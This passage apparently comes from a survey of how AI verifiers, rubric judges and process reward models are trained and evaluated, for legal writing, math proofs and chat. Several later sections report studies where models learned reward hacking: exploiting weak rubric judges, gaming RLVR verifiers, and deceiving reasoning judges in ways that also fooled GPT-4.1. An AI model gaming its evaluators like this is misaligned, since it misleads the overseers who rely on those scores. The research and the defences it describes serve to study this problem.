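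### Grading legal writing

As with proofs, a grader can't mark legal writing by matching it to a key. (Multiple-choice law questions do have keys. When these offer few options, *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that trained verifiers usually added little to a majority vote over answers.)

Shi and colleagues had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. They then measured how closely three models' marks followed the experts', where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

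| Model as grader | Case analysis | Document drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

These models from late 2025 usually recognised better answers, but each was weaker in at least one kind of work. The sample may have been small, since the whole benchmark has only 60 consultations and 40 drafting tasks. A correlation also doesn't measure how generous a grader is, so a model that gave every answer exactly 10 points too many would still score 1.

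The graders worked from detailed rubrics, which made a large difference on one question, about a couple who divorced on paper but kept living together and then disputed a lottery win. A model judge gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with one, when it noticed missing facts, a gap in the legal analysis and an uncited statute.

An older study, *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025), compared reasoning and chat models as graders of three real exams from candidates who had passed the Brazilian bar. Each exam has five parts and a maximum of 10 points. On average, o1's marks differed from the official ones by 0.19 points per part, DeepSeek-R1's by 0.22 and GPT-4o's by 0.33. GPT-4o once awarded 2 points for a question worth 1.25.

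The reasoning models' advantage here is small and based on 15 marks. All three models gave at least 7.45 to a paper whose official mark was 6.1, just above the pass mark of 6. Every candidate in the sample had passed, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have failed anyone.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Comparing models with each other is cheaper than comparing them with lawyers. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 23 models answer 74 questions from exams for Brazilian judges. Four models graded the answers using the official rubrics and ranked the 23 models almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.984 out of 1.

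Judges can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each give the right verdict on 80% of answers. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on 100% without being any more accurate. Four models might all reward long, formal answers or overlook the same outdated legal doctrine. Pires, Bonás and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they did not compare the models' marks with human marks.

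The 0.984 also describes rankings of averages, which can be reliable even when individual marks aren't, as with the proof graders. The models were easier to rank because their averages ranged widely, from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10. The graders agreed less about the marks themselves. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own answers an average of 7.43, while GPT-5.1 gave them 6.45.

As a check, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it write answers. All four graders gave these answers nearly full marks. So the graders can recognise an answer that covers everything in the rubric, but the check doesn't show whether they would catch a legal error in an answer that seemed to cover everything.

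*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can be perfect on tasks where people disagree about the right answer. If 70% of lawyers would accept an argument and 30% would reject it, a verifier that always gives the same verdict can match the verdicts of at most 70% of them.

### Rewards from written rubrics

Developers can extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work by having a model mark each answer against a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the items an answer satisfies, divided by the total weight of all items. For example, if a rubric had just three items, an essential one weighted 1, an important one weighted 0.7 and an optional one weighted 0.3, an answer that missed only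 the important item would earn 1.3 / 2, or 0.65. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the special case in which the only item is a correct final answer.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics, compared with 23.9% when the judge rated each training answer from 1 to 10 and 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer. But GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test marks, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses as a judge would also have done well on the test.

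Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found exactly this kind of exploitation. They trained a similar Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B as the judge, then had three frontier models review the results. At regular points in training, they looked at the rubric items that the judge had just begun to accept and measured how many of these all three reviewers rejected:

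| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

In a third of the wrongly accepted items, the answer met only some of several requirements. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score of the model being trained peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the judge's marks kept rising. With gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, as the judge, the score was still improving when training ended. Better judging therefore makes training on open-ended tasks more effective.

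But even a good judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When a model was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's if they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's if they graded without it. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces this kind of exploitation by randomly leaving out some of the criteria each time, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining the two kinds of reward worked better than either alone.

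### Making more tasks checkable

The set of tasks a program can check is not fixed. Developers now have coding agents write the checkers, though *Veritas* (2026) explains why this is harder than writing ordinary tests. If the task is to issue a refund, company policy may also require the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards. A checker based only on the task description would miss both rules, and training would reward agents that ignored them. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well models write checkers by running the checkers on correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool them.

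Formal languages do the same for mathematical proofs, and far more reliably. In Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Formal proofs are suitable for RLVR because the program can definitively accept or reject a proof of any length, whatever method it uses.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. If a theorem mistakenly assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof.

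Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that an AI system had found a proof of the conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. He said that the proof has a Lean certificate, which a program can check, and that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that other documents will also come with machine checks. A blog post might carry a table showing that Claude, Gemini and GPT each found it accurate, consistent, original and readable. These checks would be only as reliable as the models' judgment, and all three models could make the same mistake.

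## Can judging be trained directly?

Developers can train judging directly, and this works better than relying on practice at solving problems to improve it. In one controlled comparison, training a small model to check proofs raised its score on a held-out checking test from 48 to 75, while the same number of training updates on solving problems left the score at 48. But trained judges still miss some kinds of flaws, and a model rewarded by such a judge can learn to exploit these gaps instead of improving its work.

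### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on final answers often called flawed proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. The researchers described this as the lack of a generation-verification gap in natural-language proving, meaning that the models were no better at judging proofs than at writing them. The models' verdicts therefore could not guide further improvement.

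DeepSeek began by training a verifier. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems from a pool of 17,503, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap scored 0. The verifier then learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If it used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted score and the mathematicians' score, regardless of which was higher.

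This reward doesn't encourage the verifier to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of deserving a score of 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. Predicting 1 earns 0.6 on average, while predicting 0.5 earns only 0.5, so the verifier does best by predicting 1. Running the check many times can recover some of the lost information about doubt if the verdicts vary from run to run.

The reward also doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons, so a verifier could earn the full reward by rejecting a flawed proof for an invented fault. Wu and Raghunathan give an example of a correct verdict with useless reasons. The problem is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The answer is 48, but the solution gave 54. A verifier without special training marked the solution incorrect, then recalculated the count as 54 and concluded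 that the solution was right. A verifier they had trained pointed out that the solution had not worked through the cases of divisibility by 4.

To reward the verifier for sound reasons as well as accurate scores, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The researchers then trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no sounder.

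Kong and colleagues reduced this risk when they trained verifiers on university-level proofs. They gave a meta-verifier experts' notes on each proof and instructed it only to match the faults the verifier reported with those the experts found, without grading the proof independently. This keeps the reward closer to human judgment, but every training proof needs expert notes.

Expert marking becomes slower as proofs get harder and their errors subtler. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced it with an automatic procedure:

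1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the majority decides whether to uphold it.
3. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof receives a 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is left out.

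The procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Running many analyses also makes it more likely that at least one will identify a subtle flaw. But if none does, the flawed proof receives a 1, and further training teaches the verifier that such proofs are correct. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but gave no figures.

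### Rewarding a prover for admitting its faults

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a generator learning to write proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis

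The proof score comes from the verifier. The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. The quality of the self-analysis is a meta-verification rating from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest reward available in each case:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
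|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator accurately identifies the proof's faults and nothing if it rates the proof perfect. Proof quality still matters more than accurate self-assessment, since a half-right proof that the generator rates perfect can earn 0.50. The generator's best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

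The reward measures honesty against the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, a generator that reports the error can earn at most 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect can earn 1.

Shao and colleagues did not report what happens without the self-assessment term. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward but dropped that term, and their system still reached a gold-medal score at the 2026 IMO. The system used panels of verifiers to choose among proofs, so it relied less on the generator's ability to assess itself.

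### Who marked the results

Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's main results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of the six problems and earned partial credit on another.

These results required a long search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. The same model did all the writing and checking. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

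Some of the paper's other results depend on scores from the system's own verifier. The verifier scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category of a set of 91 high-school competition problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to score well with this verifier and the other two models were not. The verifier also scored the proofs in the experiment where repeated revision improved proofs of problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist.

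A better proof writer would also score higher, so even the results that mathematicians marked don't measure the verifier alone. The 2026 IMO gives a more direct check, since official graders marked proofs that model verifiers had already scored. Moshkov and colleagues built their system from NVIDIA's Nemotron models and had trained one of them mostly on checking. About 70% of its 414,890 training examples were assessments of proofs or assessments of other assessments.

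The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of models had each estimated about 32 points. The difference came entirely from the two failed problems, on which the models gave about four points in total instead of two. The verifiers had recognised that both proofs were mostly unsuccessful, but they and the jury still scored them too generously. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model verifiers share a blind spot, which adding more verifiers might not reveal.

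### Training to check against training to solve

DeepSeekMath-V2 combined several kinds of training, so it can't show what each contributed. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, separated them by giving copies of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, 500 updates of reinforcement learning with different rewards. One copy earned rewards for correct final answers to mathematics problems. Another learned to check steps that people had labelled in PRM800K, an older collection of short solutions. A third learned to check steps of proofs labelled with the help of the proof checker Lean. The last column gives the highest score among Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

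| Test | Before | Trained to solve | Trained to check, human labels | Trained to check, Lean labels | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

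Training Qwen3-4B to solve problems raised its accuracy at solving from 30.0% to 47.5%, but four of its five checking scores fell and the fifth improved by no more than 0.1 points. Further training on solving therefore did not substitute for training on checking, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model's earlier reasoning training had improved its checking. Wu and Raghunathan found much the same with the larger Qwen3-8B, whose checking improved only slightly after further training on solving.

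Some of the gain from training to check probably came from learning the answer format. The untrained model's balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify was 37.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring counts unreadable responses as wrong.

The improvement also depended on what the model had practised checking. The copy trained on short solutions did best on ProcessBench, which consists of short solutions, while the copy trained on proofs did best on the proof tests. Neither matched the best frontier models on any test, although those models had no special training for the task.

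To produce the Lean labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write proofs in ordinary language and pair each step with a line of Lean code. The models never saw Lean's output, so they couldn't fix their mistakes. The researchers labelled every step before the first Lean rejection as correct, and the rejected step and all later ones as wrong. Because Lean also rejects sound mathematics when the code is badly written, another model filtered out failures that came only from the code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human marking. The trained verifier is given only the ordinary-language text.

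The filter misses many of these failures. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps that the procedure had flagged for the two most common kinds of mathematical error and judged 26 of them sound. LeanPRM-Bench takes its labels from the same procedure, so the other four tests are better evidence that the training worked.

The reward discourages accepting or rejecting every step. For a flawed proof, it gives 70% weight to the share of correct steps accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps rejected, and 30% to the right verdict on the whole proof. If a proof has four correct steps followed by two wrong ones, a verifier that rejects only the last step earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. One that rejects every step earns 0.3, and one that accepts every step earns 0.

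Higher checking scores brought only a small practical benefit in one test. When the verifier chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the copy trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

### General judges that reason

In spring 2025, several teams used similar methods to train judges for everyday requests as well as mathematics. They started from pairs of answers in which one was better, so a program could reward the judge for choosing it. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 pairs without human labels. For mathematics, the worse answer was wrong. For open-ended requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so its answer didn't quite fit the original.

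Three models built on Llama-3.3-70B show how training to judge compares with general reasoning training. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style, and PPE Correctness uses answers to questions with known solutions. Scores are in percent:

| Model | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 48.6 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 46.0 | 80.8 | 71.1 |
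| J1, trained to judge | 60.0 | 82.7 | 72.9 |

Training on R1's traces achieved most of J1's improvement on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, but it did not help on JudgeBench. J1 was trained on both orders of each pair, and JudgeBench's scoring requires judging both, which may explain much of J1's advantage. In the 8-billion-parameter version, judge training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 32.3% to 42.0%, but average accuracy over the two orders rose only from about 55% to 57%. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a reward for being right in both orders, the share reached 45.4%.

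In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a judge benefits from learning to reason. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate about 9,000 verdicts and another to imitate the same verdicts with written reasoning. The copy trained on verdicts alone averaged 76.6 on three judging benchmarks, and the copy trained with reasoning averaged 79.2. Almost all of the improvement came from the two benchmarks other than RewardBench. The reasoning was written by stronger models, such as o3, so the second copy may also have learned things from it that it could not have learned from the verdicts alone.

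The finished RM-R1 judge solves mathematics and coding problems itself before comparing the answers, and writes its own weighted criteria for chat requests. On RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone raised the original model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding the written criteria, sorting requests by type and first training the model to imitate reasoning raised the score to 91.4. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

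DeepSeek's judge for general requests, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), writes principles for judging each request, criticises the answers and then scores them. It averaged 69.9 on a group of judging benchmarks, compared with 67.5 without the principles. Combining 32 judgments raised the average to 71.0. The average rose to 72.8 when another model, trained to recognise good judgments, first discarded the worse half. Checking the judge's work therefore helped here, as it had with proofs.

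Written reasoning didn't always help. On PPE Correctness, a conventional reward model that outputs only a score reached 66.7 after training on compatible data, while the reasoning judge reached 59.8, or 63.2 with all 32 judgments and the filter. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 pairs from RewardBench. It did worse than a smaller DeepSeek model trained to judge, so they concluded that R1's long reasoning adds little to general judging.

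### Training a PRM on steps and final answers

Labels for individual steps are expensive, while a program can label final answers cheaply. Gan and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on both. Their PRM estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid argument or repairs a broken one. Together, these estimates determine the chance that the argument is valid at the end, so a right or wrong final answer provides information about every earlier step. The team used a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K, plus three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one.

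Gan and colleagues tested the PRM at locating errors, at choosing which partial solutions to continue during a search, and as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the accuracy of the models it guided or trained, in percent:

| PRM training | ProcessBench score | Accuracy with guided search | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 58.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
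| Final answers only | 56.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Both, without repair | 64.5 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Both, with repair | 65.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

Neither kind of label was enough to make the PRM good at locating errors. Final answers alone accounted for most of the improvement in guiding a search. Allowing for repairs helped search more than it helped locate errors, perhaps because ProcessBench tests only whether the PRM finds the first error, not what happens afterwards.

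In the reinforcement learning test, the PRM supplied rewards only when every attempt at a problem was wrong, because a model learns nothing from such problems under ordinary RLVR. The trained model averaged 65.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 63.0% without a PRM. The whole gain came from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9% with the PRM and 23.3% without it. On the other five tests, the average was 70.7% with the PRM and 70.9% without it. A poor PRM can do harm, since rewards from a conventional one trained on step labels left the model at 59.0%, compared with 63.0% without a PRM and 59.2% before any training.

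### Generators that learn to satisfy the judge

A judge faces a harder test when its scores are used to train another model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The verifier checks only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair correct earns the same reward as a fully correct one.

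Realistic tasks can have similar gaps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR on reasoning tasks exploited the verifier's assumptions about what counts as correct. Their outputs passed the check without the reasoning the tasks were supposed to require.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120B, which they used as the standard of quality. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning and others did not. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge differed much less after this training than before it. They then used the judges to train chat models.

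During that training, with a judge that didn't reason, the chat model's rewards kept rising while gpt-oss-120B's scores for its answers began to fall. With a reasoning judge, the chat model came to score very highly with gpt-oss-120B as well. But when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of giving better answers, even though the judges' prompt included a rule against such answers.

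The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard, a popular chat benchmark. On creative writing, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above o4-mini. A judge that resists simple tricks can therefore still reward more effective ones, and scores from a second judge may not expose them. The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a source of rewards.

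One remedy is to keep training the verifier on the generator's latest work, as Shao and colleagues did. This closes a loophole only if the labelling process detects it. Another remedy is to test the verifier for weaknesses before a model trains against it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes an audit meant to detect dangerous verifiers at this stage.

Developers can also check the verifier's decisions during training. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a program to prove that code meets its specification, and an integrity audit that can overrule that program. With this reward and a separate model specialised in proofs, accuracy on DafnyBench, a set of verified-programming tasks, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. As with a theorem in Lean, a valid proof gives little assurance if the specification is too weak.

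The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists other defences, including combining many imperfect verifiers and having one model attack a verifier while another repairs it. It notes that a learned verifier's reliability has to be measured and isn't guaranteed. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) criticises judges that give an agent only a number for each step, because agents can exploit the number and can't tell from it how to correct a mistake.

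Combining verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. At the 2026 IMO, two groups of model verifiers overrated the same proofs. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, answers that fooled one company's judge also fooled another's. Developers therefore still need people, or a checking program where one exists, to review samples of the generator's work throughout training.
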